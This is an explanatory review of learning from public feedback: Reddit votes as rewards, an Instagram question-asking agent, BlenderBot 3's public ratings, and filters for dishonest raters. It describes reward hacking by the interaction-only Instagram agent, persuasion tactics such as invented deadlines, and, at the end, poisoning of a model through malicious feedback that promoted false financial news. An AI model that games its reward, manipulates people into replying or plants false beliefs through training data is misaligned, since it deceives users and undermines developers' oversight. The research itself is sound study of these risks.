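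Like Askell and colleagues, this team used votes mainly as preparation. They trained the reward model further on their company's own preference data before using it to train a chat model. The chat model scored 64.5 on an internal programming test and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 when the reward model had skipped the forum stage. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, used user-written texts instead of votes, giving them to their reward model as reference answers for scoring new replies.

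### KARMA, a model trained on Reddit's approval

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used Reddit votes, which produce points called karma, as the reward itself. They wanted language models to get better at "reading the room", or judging when a joke, sympathy or bluntness suits a conversation. They used about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities.

Raw scores would mostly have reflected the size of each community, so Scott and Roberts compared each comment's score with that of its parent, the comment it replied to. A comment counted as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of its parent's, so a reply to a comment with 200 points needed 80, while a reply to one with 5 points needed only 2. This makes large and small communities more comparable, but each label then depends on how many votes the parent happened to get, so a witty reply with 70 points can fail while a dull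 one with 2 points passes. The parent has also had longer to collect votes because it was posted first.

The reward model was a language model with a billion parameters. It estimated the probability that a comment was rewarding, given the comment, its parent, the post and some competing replies. Scott and Roberts withheld the name of the subreddit, the author and the time. The model was right 70.8% of the time on comments that weren't in its training data.

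They then used it to train six other language models of between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote replies to about 100,000 prompts, with the estimated probability as its reward and the usual penalty for moving too far from its starting point. One version of each model was trained on ordinary chat prompts, without any Reddit text, and the other on Reddit conversations. The table shows how many of the six models improved on each test, with Falcon-7B's scores as an example.

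| Test | Improved with chat prompts | Improved with Reddit prompts | Falcon-7B: before / chat / Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising humour (higher is better) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.512 / 0.528 / 0.535 |
| Classifying sentiment (higher is better) | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.629 / 0.634 / 0.626 |
| Stereotype bias (lower is better) | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | −0.123 / −0.268 / −0.221 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.068 / 0.038 / 0.078 |
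| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.470 / 0.355 / 0.210 |
| Truthfulness (higher is better) | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | −21.6 / −35.1 / −38.4 |
| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.653 / 0.643 / 0.623 |

The humour gains are consistent but tiny. Half the benchmark's texts are jokes, so guessing would score 0.5. The six models scored between 0.489 and 0.512 before training, and the best one reached 0.535 afterward. The average gain was about one percentage point with chat prompts and one and a half with Reddit prompts. Scott and Roberts report that the improvement is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but even the best model still misclassified nearly half the texts. The smallest model rose from 0.489 to exactly 0.500 in both versions, which is also what a model would score by giving the same answer every time.

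The results for bias and toxicity favour chat prompts. The bias test measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one that goes against the stereotype. All six models moved away from stereotypes with chat prompts. Racial bias did not improve, however, and Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward model passed it on. Five of the six models had also started below zero. If zero means no preference between the two sentences, these models already leaned against stereotypes, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean they became fairer. Toxicity fell in five models with chat prompts. With Reddit prompts, it rose in the two Falcon models and the Llama model and fell in the three Pythia models.

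Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they like to hear, also fell in five models with chat prompts, but not by a statistically significant amount overall. Reddit prompts lowered it much further in both Falcon models and raised it in the other four. These mixed results don't support the simple claim that votes teach flattery. Reddit votes come from onlookers as well as from the person receiving the reply, and onlookers may enjoy a put-down, so the incentive differs from that of an assistant that learns from its own user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

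Truthfulness fell most. After training with chat prompts, every model did worse on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Scott and Roberts state that factuality declined in all conditions, but their figures show that truthfulness rose in all three Pythia models with Reddit prompts. Two of these models, with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, began at −17.5 and −23.2 but ended at almost the same score, −5.435 and −5.436. In the same condition they also received identical scores for bias and for sycophancy. Both may have collapsed into similar behaviour, or the table may contain an error, so these increases are poor evidence that Reddit prompts made the models more truthful.

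The losses with chat prompts are harder to dismiss because these models saw no Reddit text and so can't have copied falsehoods from it. The harm must have come from the reward or the training procedure. Scott and Roberts considered whether the models had forgotten facts. General knowledge fell in all twelve comparisons, but never by more than 0.03, which seems too little to explain the damage. They conclude that Reddit users reward comments for qualities that compete with accuracy. This is plausible, since a confident half-truth often reads better than a careful answer. But the experiment had no control model trained on a different reward, such as one from paid raters or shuffled votes, so training these models on any imperfect reward might have had much the same effect.

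### Better at predicting votes, worse as a reward

Scott and Roberts built a second reward model that added the subreddit's name and each comment's date and time to the input. It predicted votes better, raising the F1 score from 0.717 to 0.752. F1 combines the share of "rewarding" predictions that are correct with the share of rewarding comments the model identifies. The researchers then used this reward model to train two models with a billion parameters each. Falcon-1B became more toxic and more sycophantic than it had been before any training, and its humour score fell from 0.498 to 0.491. Pythia-1B's humour score fell from 0.500 to 0.499, but its toxicity and sycophancy scores were better than with the original reward model.

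A more accurate reward model can be less useful for training an agent. Suppose that 80% of comments in a busy subreddit count as rewarding, whatever they contain, and 30% in a quiet one. A reward model that takes the subreddit as input can label every comment in the first as rewarding and every comment in the second as unrewarding. If both subreddits supply the same number of comments, it will be right 75% of the time, compared with 70.8% for KARMA's text-only model. But an agent learns by comparing the rewards for different replies, and this model gives every reply in the same subreddit the same score, so the agent would learn nothing about writing.

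Real reward models are less extreme, but the subreddit and the hour of posting do predict votes, and an agent can't change either by choosing better words. Scott and Roberts describe the problem as shortcut learning, where a model relies on easy clues instead of what it was meant to learn. Chat prompts worsen the problem because they have no subreddit or posting time, so the reward model receives arbitrary values in those fields.

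Instead of withholding information about the community, a reward model could use it to estimate separately how many of a comment's points come from its setting and how many from its text, then pass only the second number to the agent. The timing rule similarly uses posting times to make votes better evidence. KARMA's second reward model didn't separate the two. With only two small models and one mixed result, the experiment shows that better vote prediction doesn't guarantee a better reward, but not that information about the community is harmful.

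### Telling the model which community it is writing for

In an earlier project, *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave the model the community's name. They argue that pooling everyone's votes produces bland answers for an average user who doesn't exist. They assembled about 1.37 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits on science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. Many of these subreddits discuss the same subjects but have different values or rules. For instance, readers on r/AskHistorians expect detailed answers with sources, while those on r/History don't insist on them.

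Kumar and colleagues put the subreddit's name in front of the question during both training and use, so the model can answer the same question differently for different subreddits. They applied the timing rule and kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Then they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the pairs using direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

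Comparing comments in pairs also prevents the shortcut that probably spoiled KARMA's second reward model. KARMA scored each comment separately, so that model could improve its predictions by using which subreddits give out points easily. Both comments in a pair come from the same thread, so knowing that a subreddit is busy doesn't help to predict which one won. The subreddit's name can help only if it reveals what kind of comment that community prefers.

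When Kumar and colleagues trained reward models with and without the names, the effect on accuracy was small:

| Subject | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

Most of what these models could predict was therefore common to all the communities in a group. Wang, Lin and colleagues found something similar on Stack Exchange. A reward model trained only on votes from the mathematics site learned about as much about general preferences as one trained on votes from the whole network. A model may also be able to infer some of a community's taste without being given its name. The audience for a question on r/Conservative is often obvious from the question itself, and Kumar and colleagues found that the name helped less when a classifier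 could guess the subreddit from the question.

The difference was larger in the answers that the trained models wrote. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. It chose the model that was given the subreddit's name over a similar model that wasn't in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the subject. When the researchers gave their model the name of a random subreddit from the same group instead, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with answers written for the right subreddit. The swap hurt answers about politics most, which makes sense if political communities differ more in values than finance communities do.

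Human raters also preferred the answers with the right name, by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. On r/Conservative the margin was 50.6% to 27.6%, but the results for history were mixed. The raters were guessing what a community would upvote, and many weren't regular members. The researchers asked those who didn't know a subreddit to browse it for five to ten minutes first. Raters who were new to a community, or GPT-4, might reward an answer for matching an outsider's stereotype of it. Posting the answers and counting real votes would have been a better test, but it would have meant experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

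ComPO falls between Cobot's separate learner for each user and a single model for everyone. All communities share one language model, so a small subreddit, unlike a new user of Cobot, benefits from what the model learned from other communities. But vote totals don't show disagreement within a community, and Reddit doesn't publish who voted for what. A member who usually disagrees with the majority therefore gets the answer the majority prefers. Kumar and colleagues warn that such a model may repeat a community's prejudices and reinforce echo chambers.

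KARMA's text-only reward works for any prompt, including one from a person who belongs to no subreddit, and it can't favour a community's views when that community isn't specified. It rewards the average taste of 14,000 audiences, some of which want opposite things. ComPO can satisfy those audiences separately, but only if someone specifies the audience. ComPO also doesn't prevent the loss of truthfulness that Scott and Roberts observed, because its judges predicted upvotes and a popular falsehood would have counted as a success.

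## An agent that learned which questions Instagram users answer

To find out how people react to an agent's own messages, researchers have to let it post some. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this on Instagram in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*. Over eight months, their agent posted 236,000 questions as comments under people's public photographs. Nobody was obliged to answer, and about 70,000 got a response.

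This earlier study was published shortly before ChatGPT came out, and its agent was built from much smaller models. The agent was meant to improve a vision model, a program that answers questions about photographs. Vision models usually learn from pictures that people have labelled, and labelling is tedious. ImageNet, a widely used collection, required 14 million labels. But the person who posted a photograph often knows what is in it and may enjoy talking about it.

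The agent took a randomly chosen new photograph, composed a question and posted it underneath. Another program, the parser, looked for an answer in any reply, and the vision model then trained on the photograph, question and answer. In one exchange that Krishna and colleagues published, the agent asked about a dessert and learned that it was coconut cake. In another, it asked whether something was a real bird, and the owner replied that it was a crocodile.

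### Useful questions and answerable questions

Research on active learning studies how a program should choose which labels to request, so that it improves as much as possible from as few as possible. A common approach is to ask about whatever the model is least certain of. This research usually assumes an "oracle" that answers every request. In *Active Learning for Visual Question Answering* (2017), for example, a vision model picks an informative question about an image in each round and gets the answer from an oracle. Instagram users can ignore the question, so Krishna and colleagues gave their agent a reward with two parts:

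R = α · R_interaction + (1 − α) · R_knowledge

The knowledge reward, R_knowledge, is the vision model's uncertainty about the answer, so it is high when the model would probably learn something from an answer. The interaction reward, R_interaction, is a prediction between 0 and 1 of whether the question will get an informative reply. The designers choose α, also between 0 and 1, to weight the two rewards. Setting α to 0 leaves only the knowledge reward, which is ordinary active learning.

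Suppose a photograph shows a rhinoceros standing in front of an elephant. The agent could ask "What colour is the grass?" or "What is in front of the elephant?" In this invented example, the grass question has a 50% chance of an answer, but the vision model's uncertainty is only 0.1. The rhinoceros question has a 30% chance of an answer and an uncertainty of 0.8. With α at 0.5, the rewards are

- grass: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30
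- rhinoceros: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

so the agent learns to prefer the rhinoceros question, even though fewer people answer it. With α at 0.9, the rewards are 0.46 and 0.35, and the agent asks about the grass. The preference also changes as the vision model learns. Once it recognises rhinoceroses and its uncertainty has dropped to 0.05, the reward for that question at α = 0.5 falls to about 0.18, and the agent moves on to something else.

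Adding the two parts can give a high reward to a question that few people would answer. A third question might ask which hand a person in the background is holding up to their eyes. If the uncertainty is 0.9 but only 2% of people would answer, its reward at α = 0.5 is 0.46, well above the grass question's. Yet 1,000 such questions would bring only 20 answers. Multiplying the chance of an answer by the uncertainty would put this question last (0.018, against 0.05 for the grass and 0.24 for the rhinoceros). A weighted sum gives the same order only if the designers choose a suitable α, such as 0.7 in this example.

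### Learning from silence

Krishna and colleagues labelled each past question by the response it got, without asking anyone to rate the questions. A question was a positive example if it had brought new information and a negative example if it hadn't, whether because nobody replied or because the reply was something like "What do you mean?" They then trained a classifier on these labels to predict whether a new question would bring new information.

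The study dealt with sparse feedback by getting a training example from every question, whereas most of Cobot's actions produced none. The classifier could also generalise. If people ignored questions about counting the branches on a tree, it could predict that they would ignore questions about counting the windows on a house.

Silence is easier to interpret after a question than after a remark. Cobot's users may have stopped giving feedback because they were satisfied, but this agent needed an answer, so silence was a failure even if the user was content. A single silence is still weak evidence, because the owner of the photograph may not have seen the comment or may not read English. Such cases do little harm if they are equally common for every kind of question.

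Unlike Cobot, the agent did not learn individual tastes, because it interacted with a very large number of people only once each. It could learn that counting questions were generally unpopular, but not that a particular birdwatcher loved them. It could still adapt its questions to the photograph, which may partly reflect what the owner likes to talk about.

The labels also contained errors. In *The challenge with interacting with models*, a university lecture, Krishna reports that 73% of the replies the parser classified as answers were answers, and that the parser found 67% of all real answers. If those figures held throughout the deployment, about a quarter of the positive examples were wrong, and a third of the real answers counted against the questions that prompted them. The two kinds of error largely cancel out in the overall response rate. They do more harm if some kinds of question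 attract replies that are easier to parse, because the agent would then learn to favor those questions even if people didn't answer them more often.

Even if every question had provided a training example, the agent could not have learned to write from scratch. Krishna and colleagues estimate that trial and error over all possible sentences takes hundreds of millions of interactions, and people would abandon the agent long before that. They began by training a generator on existing questions about images, which learned to represent each question as a list of 500 numbers and to turn the list back into a sentence. During the deployment, the agent's policy chose only the numbers, and the part that wrote the sentence stayed fixed. Most choices therefore produced a sensible question, and the reward applied to one choice rather than to each word.

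### What the agents achieved

Krishna and colleagues compared the full agent with three others. One had only the knowledge reward, and another only the interaction reward. The third had both rewards, plus one for grammatical language, but could change its wording instead of using the fixed generator.

| Agent | Informative response rate at the end | Accuracy of the vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 33%, up from 22% | 39.4%, up from 18.1% |
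| Knowledge reward only | 12.3% | 31.4%, levelling off |
| Interaction reward only | Highest of the four | No useful improvement |
| Both rewards, free wording | 6%, when the researchers stopped it | No useful improvement |

The agent with only the knowledge reward asked long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools were designed for a left-handed or a right-handed person. It posted 274,893 questions and received about 30,000 responses, fewer than half as many as the full agent received. But after equal numbers of responses, the two agents' vision models were about equally accurate. The full agent's advantage therefore came from getting more answers, and its easier questions do not seem to have made each answer less useful.

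The agent trained with only the interaction reward got the most answers but learned almost nothing from them. In a simple form of reward hacking, it settled on a small set of questions, mainly about colours and the time of day, and its vision model overfit to the answers.

Letting the agent word its questions freely failed for a different reason. An agent that searches through all possible sentences can produce questions like "What umbrella is upside blue?", an example Krishna gives in his lecture. People stopped answering, so the agent had even fewer positive examples to learn from, and its questions got worse.

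The researchers estimated how much better the full agent could have done by paying people to edit its questions so that more users would answer, while keeping the original intention. The edited questions had a response rate of 37%, only slightly above the agent's final 33%.

The full agent learned to ask more often about materials, colours and whether something was present ("Is that a bear?"). It asked fewer questions about numbers, actions and reasons, which take more effort or have several possible answers. It also mentioned recognisable things in the picture more often. *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, illustrates why phrasing matters. "What type of animal is that?" might get a sarcastic answer or none, while "Is that a dog I see?" is more likely to get the correction "No, that's a deer."

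However, the system made poor use of such corrections. In his lecture, Krishna gives the example of a user who was asked what the cat was doing and replied that the animal was a goat trying to climb a tree. He lists the failure to use these replies as a limitation, along with the lack of longer conversations. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025) argues for a fuller kind of learning, in which humans and machines align their understanding through continuing interaction, but a single question and answer leaves little room for this.

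The gain in vision accuracy is substantial but specific to this setting. The researchers tested the models on 50,104 questions about social media images, with answers from paid workers. Training on the same number of labels from existing data sets raised accuracy only from 11.2% to 17.5%. But the agent's own data came from photographs much like those in the test, so the comparison shows only that the agent adapted to Instagram, and its data may not be better for other purposes. The final model still got three out of five questions wrong.

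### Replies and approval

Krishna and colleagues describe the interaction reward as a guide to the community's "prosocial norms". This seems too generous, because the reward measured whether a reply contained an answer and ignored its tone. It would count an irritated "It's grass, obviously" as a success and a warm "Thank you, glad you like it!" as a failure. That rule is right for collecting data, but to learn whether people welcomed the questions, the researchers would have had to ask them, or count how many deleted the comment or blocked the account.

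An earlier experiment by members of the same team shows how much the response rate depends on persuasion. In *AI-Based Request Augmentation to Increase Crowdsourcing Participation*, Park, Krishna and colleagues (2019) added phrases to simple questions on Instagram, such as a compliment about a statue in the photograph. The response rate was 15.8% for the plain questions and 58.1% when a machine learning model wrote phrases to suit the picture. Adding a compliment to "Where is this place?" doesn't change the information requested, so the extra replies came from the way the agent asked.

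Krishna, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction*, describe nine of these strategies. Some are friendly, such as showing an interest in the subject. Others are closer to sales techniques, such as inventing a deadline or giving an irrelevant reason for the question. They warn that automating such techniques could influence people's emotions and behaviour on a large scale, and recommend that agents identify themselves as bots. The later agent's fixed generator could only ask questions, which limited its use of these techniques. An agent with a modern language model and the same reward would have many more ways to get a reply, including flattery and deliberate mistakes that people feel compelled to correct.

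### People who had not volunteered

The paid workers who checked the questions for offensive content before the agent posted them knew the purpose of the study, but the Instagram users had not agreed to take part. Stanford's ethics board approved the experiment, and each question began with "We are a computer science research project." Two days after the agent posted a question, the researchers sent the user a private message, even if the user had not replied, explaining how the answers would be used and how to withdraw.

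The burden fell mostly on people who showed no interest. About 166,000 questions from the full agent and 245,000 from the agent with only the knowledge reward brought no informative response. Each question involved an unrequested comment followed by an unrequested message. People who ignored both still contributed training data, because their silence became a negative example.

Using the photographs raises a question of consent even though they were public. The CITI Program, which provides training in research ethics, cites a study in which four out of five people who posted on Twitter knew their posts were public but still expected researchers to ask for consent before using them. Krishna and colleagues did limit the intrusion. When the agent that could word its questions freely became incoherent, they stopped it. They also found that identifying the agent as an AI made no statistically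 significant difference to the response rate.

The agent started every conversation, which gave some protection against dishonest answers because Instagram users could not seek it out and coordinate an attack. Stanford HAI contrasts it with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages on Twitter after users taught it to. Individual Instagram users could still joke or lie, but in the team's earlier experiment, 95.5% of the responses to relevant questions contained the correct answer.

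### Would the same questions work elsewhere?

Instagram may be an unusually good place to ask simple questions. Several of the published replies seem to come from businesses, including one that answered a question about a counter by listing its chocolates and sweets. Replying to strangers gives these businesses free publicity. On Stack Exchange, "What colour is that vase?" would look like spam, while a difficult "why" question might do well.

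Even on Instagram, what worked for one subject did not always work for another. In the experiment with added phrases, the researchers trained the phrase-writing models on one subject, such as travel, and tested them on others. Questions that complimented the user's expertise had a response rate of 72.9% on the original subject but only 29.6% on the new ones. For questions that showed an interest in the subject, the rate rose from 45.3% to 85.4%. The team posted only about 100 questions per strategy, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the reversal is large.

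On a platform with more arguments, rewarding an agent for replies could teach it to start arguments. *@grokSet* (2026), a data set of about 1.1 million messages from 241,386 users, documents language models taking part in public conversations on social media, including politically and socially sensitive ones. In August 2026, Stanford HAI reported a Stanford-led study that found that X's "For You" algorithm treats outrage as interest. An agent trained on X to maximise replies could make the same error, because the classifier would count each angry answer as a success.

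## BlenderBot 3 and the problem of dishonest raters

The Instagram agent chose whom to question, so people who wanted to mislead it could not seek it out. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 lacked this protection. In August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out, Meta put it on a public website where any adult in the United States could talk to it and rate its messages. *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) reported that the bot began making offensive remarks almost at once, some of them antisemitic, and that Meta defended its decision to hold a public demonstration.

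*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model with up to 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and store facts from the conversation. The researchers wanted the public to help train it because paid workers are expensive and their conversations may not reflect what ordinary users care about. But some people would give false feedback, out of carelessness or for fun, so the researchers needed a way to learn from the others.

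### Thumbs, reasons and free text

Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on every message. A thumbs-down opened a menu of five reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam-like, or other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, which let users answer in their own words. The researchers planned to retrain the bot on large batches of feedback instead of having it learn during the conversation, so they had time to filter each batch first.

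Before the launch, the team used paid workers to test how much each kind of feedback helped. The workers rated 33.2% of the replies from an earlier model, BlenderBot 2, as good. Training on thumbs raised this to 37.8%, and training on free text raised it to 37.0%. Corrections to the specific step that had gone wrong, such as a better search query, raised it to 42.0%, and combining these corrections with thumbs raised it to 47.0%. Detailed feedback helped more but took more effort to give.

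*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months of the bot's deployment. Although 31% of users clicked a thumb at least once, only about 4.5% of the bot's messages received one, split almost evenly between up and down. Three paid workers also judged a sample of the messages. They rated 82.5% of the messages without feedback as good, compared with 89.7% of those that users had liked and 38.4% of those that users had marked off topic. A thumbs-down for going off topic was therefore much more informative than a thumbs-up.

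In about a quarter of the conversations, an automatic safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. Xu and colleagues call these conversations adversarial, but much of the feedback in them seems to have been sincere. When users marked a message off topic, the paid workers agreed that it was bad about as often as they did in ordinary conversations. Likes were a little less reliable. Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate it honestly, so rudeness alone is a poor reason to throw away a person's votes.

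### How to estimate a rater's reliability

A better approach is to check how well a person's votes fit with everyone else's. The votes can't be compared directly, because two users of a chatbot rarely rate the same message. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, therefore used a model to make the comparison:

1. Divide all the labels into several groups and set one group aside.
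2. Train a model on the remaining groups.
3. Ask the model to predict the labels in the group set aside, and record where it disagrees with the users.
4. Repeat this for each group, then work out how often each user disagreed with the model.

Ju and colleagues divided the data by label, so the model that checked some of a user's labels could have been trained on that user's other labels. The following example sets aside all of one person's labels at once, which gives a cleaner comparison with everybody else.

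Suppose ten users each label ten messages as good or bad. Eight honest users label everything correctly and two inverters reverse every label, which gives 80 correct labels and 20 wrong ones. To check an honest user, the program trains a model on the other nine users, who supply 70 correct labels and 20 wrong ones. To check an inverter, it trains on 80 correct labels and 10 wrong ones. Most of the labels are correct in both cases, so assume the model judges nine of the user's ten messages correctly. An honest user then disagrees with the model once, and an inverter disagrees nine times.

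| Rule | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80 | 20 |
| Remove every label that disagrees with the model | 72 | 2 |
| Remove every user who disagrees more than half the time | 80 | 0 |

Removing single labels discards one correct label from each honest user, because the filter relies on the model even where the model is wrong. It also keeps one wrong label from each inverter, where the model made the same mistake. Removing whole users avoids both errors because the decision is based on the pattern across ten labels.

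That advantage shrinks if the inverters are honest half the time. They then disagree with the model on about five labels out of ten, which is at the threshold. Removing them would eliminate ten wrong labels but also discard ten correct ones. Ju and colleagues therefore also tried a combined rule that removes the worst users and then any suspicious labels from everyone else.

A gentler method discounts a user's labels without banning the user. It gives each label the score

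score = α · f + (1 − α) · g

where f is the probability that the model assigns to this label and g is the average of f over the same user's other labels. The designers choose α, between 0 and 1, and remove labels that score below a cut-off. Suppose α is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.5, and the model gives a surprising label a probability of 0.3. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.6 and the label stays. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.25 and the label goes. A good record therefore earns a user some room to disagree.

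All these methods need several labels from each person, and many people who rate a chatbot click very few thumbs.

### What the filters recovered

To measure how well the filters worked, Ju and colleagues had to know which labels were false. They took sentences that paid workers had labelled safe or unsafe, gave about ten to each simulated user, and made half of the users trolls. Ordinary trolls flipped 80% of their labels, while careless trolls added random labels. "Gaslight" trolls supplied only unsafe sentences that were hard to recognise, and marked them all safe. They then trained a classifier on the labels that each filter kept. The table shows the classifier's error rate on correctly labelled sentences, where random guessing would give 50%.

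| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Careless trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove single labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove whole users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove users, then labels | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Score with the user's record | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined rule recovered 19 of the 23 percentage points that perfect removal would have gained. It caught 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad. This trade-off was worthwhile with so many trolls, but a community with few trolls would lose honest labels for little benefit.

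Ju and colleagues tested the filters only with trolls as half the users, so their results do not show what share of trolls would make filtering fail. Without a filter, the classifier did no better than guessing once half of all labels were wrong. The ten-user example suggests that a filter would also fail at around that point. With five users who invert every label, an honest user is checked against a model trained on 40 correct labels and 50 wrong ones, and so looks like a troll. With six, the inverters are the majority and the filter removes the honest users. The tests did not reach this point because the ordinary trolls labelled a fifth of their sentences correctly, which left about 60% of all labels correct.

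The filters failed against gaslight trolls, even though honest labels were just as common. Nobody had labelled any of the difficult unsafe sentences correctly, so the training data contained nothing to contradict the trolls' labels. Removing whole users discarded only trolls' examples and caught 63% of them, yet the classifier's error rate rose from 21% to 38%. The increase is hard to explain, but it is a reason to judge a filter by the performance of the resulting model as well as by the number of trolls it catches.

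Filtering made much less difference when the team retrained BlenderBot in 2023. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs from the public, and it matched paid workers' judgements 80.7% of the time. Removing users who disagreed too often raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on only 22,928 labels from paid workers reached 88.8%. Paid workers also labelled the test data, which favours the model trained on their labels, but the results still suggest that trolls were not the main weakness of the public's feedback. The simulation had included far more dishonest labels than the website seems to have received.

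The public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings covered so few messages that they were more useful for training a reward model than for training the chatbot directly. The retrained chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, learned from a reward model that combined these ratings with paid labels and safety data. Paid workers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3% for its predecessor. The public also liked more of its messages (3.47%, up from 2.12%), although they still rated very few.

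### Honest people who disagree

The labels in the ten-user example would be the same if the two inverters sincerely disliked everything the other eight liked. In that case, the filter would remove two honest users, a fifth of the community.

Most minorities disagree with the majority only on some subjects. Suppose two users share the majority's opinion of seven messages and sincerely differ on three about politics. They disagree less than half the time, so the rule that removes whole users keeps them. The rule that removes single labels keeps most of their seven conventional labels but deletes most of the other three, so the two users still seem to be taking part even though most of their disagreement is gone.

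More recent methods estimate each rater's reliability and the correct labels together. They can start from the majority's labels, estimate how often each rater is right, give better raters more weight, recalculate the labels, and repeat until they stop changing. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this approach to language models and gives the most reliable feedback more weight during training. In the simplest version, a rater who is right with probability r gets the weight log(r / (1 − r)). This is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 at 60% and 0 at 50%. At 10% it is −2.2, so the method counts that person's votes in reverse. This makes use of votes from a troll who always gives the wrong answer, but it would also count a sincere dissenter's votes for the other side.

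Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common reliability measures on 123 people who had rated 350 items for harmful language and 207 online workers who had taken a survey. Earlier checks had identified 15% of the first group and 19% of the second as spammers. Filtering raters by these measures often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. It worked best when it removed fewer than 5% of raters, and on the survey it was never more accurate than labelling nobody a spammer.

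One cause was a wrong idea of how spammers behave. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and the recognisable ones tended to repeat the same answer. A rater who always gives the most popular answer earns a higher agreement score than one who thinks about each question and sometimes dissents. Fleisig and colleagues found only two suitable data sets, and the earlier checks may have misclassified some people. Even so, their results are a strong argument against removing a large share of raters for disagreement alone.

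Judging raters by their own consistency does not solve the problem either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, but it is unclear whether the new verdicts were better. The raters' backgrounds and personalities explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not solve the problem by recruiting a more consistent type of person.

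### What could tell a troll from a dissenter

Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence from outside the ratings. For example, a chatbot's developers could check raters against known answers by asking them to rate gibberish or a reply that gets simple arithmetic wrong. These questions should catch someone who inverts every label without failing someone who has unusual political opinions, but they would miss trolls who misbehave only on certain subjects. Developers can also identify careless raters by recording how long people spend on each rating, though a determined liar may take as long as an honest person.

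The reasons raters give are another kind of evidence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on which raters disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive. The raters had highlighted the words that justified their choice. Pairs who chose different labels overlapped in their highlighting about as much as pairs who chose the same label, and some of the pairs who disagreed highlighted exactly the same words. They seem to have read the post in the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert read minority labels from two data sets and judged most to be valid opinions. BlenderBot's menu and free-text replies could have supported similar checks, although a troll can also invent a reason.

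Developers can also look for disagreements between groups of raters. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate correct answer for each group, so raters lose credibility only when they depart from their own group's answer. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, it recovered the minority's opinions much better than methods that assume one correct answer for everyone. Its reliability estimates also correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for a standard method.

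This requires knowing who belongs to which group and having enough ratings from each one. It also assumes that a group's members agree, which leaves the same problem for dissenters within a minority. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers without background information could infer the groups from people's behaviour. That could backfire with dishonest raters, because trolls who vote alike would look like a minority with its own opinions.

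### Can a few users change a model for everyone?

Research on poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data, suggests that a few trolls can influence a model even when most feedback is honest. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user whose only access to the training process was writing prompts and rating replies. When the researchers retrained models on this feedback mixed with ordinary feedback, the malicious votes changed how the models answered other people.

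In one experiment, 200 of 2,000 training examples were malicious and promoted false financial news. The model then picked the false claim on 80.7% of two-choice questions, up from 34%. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still picked the false claim 73% of the time. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the total, probably because ordinary feedback mostly concerned other subjects and did little to contradict the false claim. Similarly, gaslight trolls had succeeded because no honest user had judged the sentences they chose.

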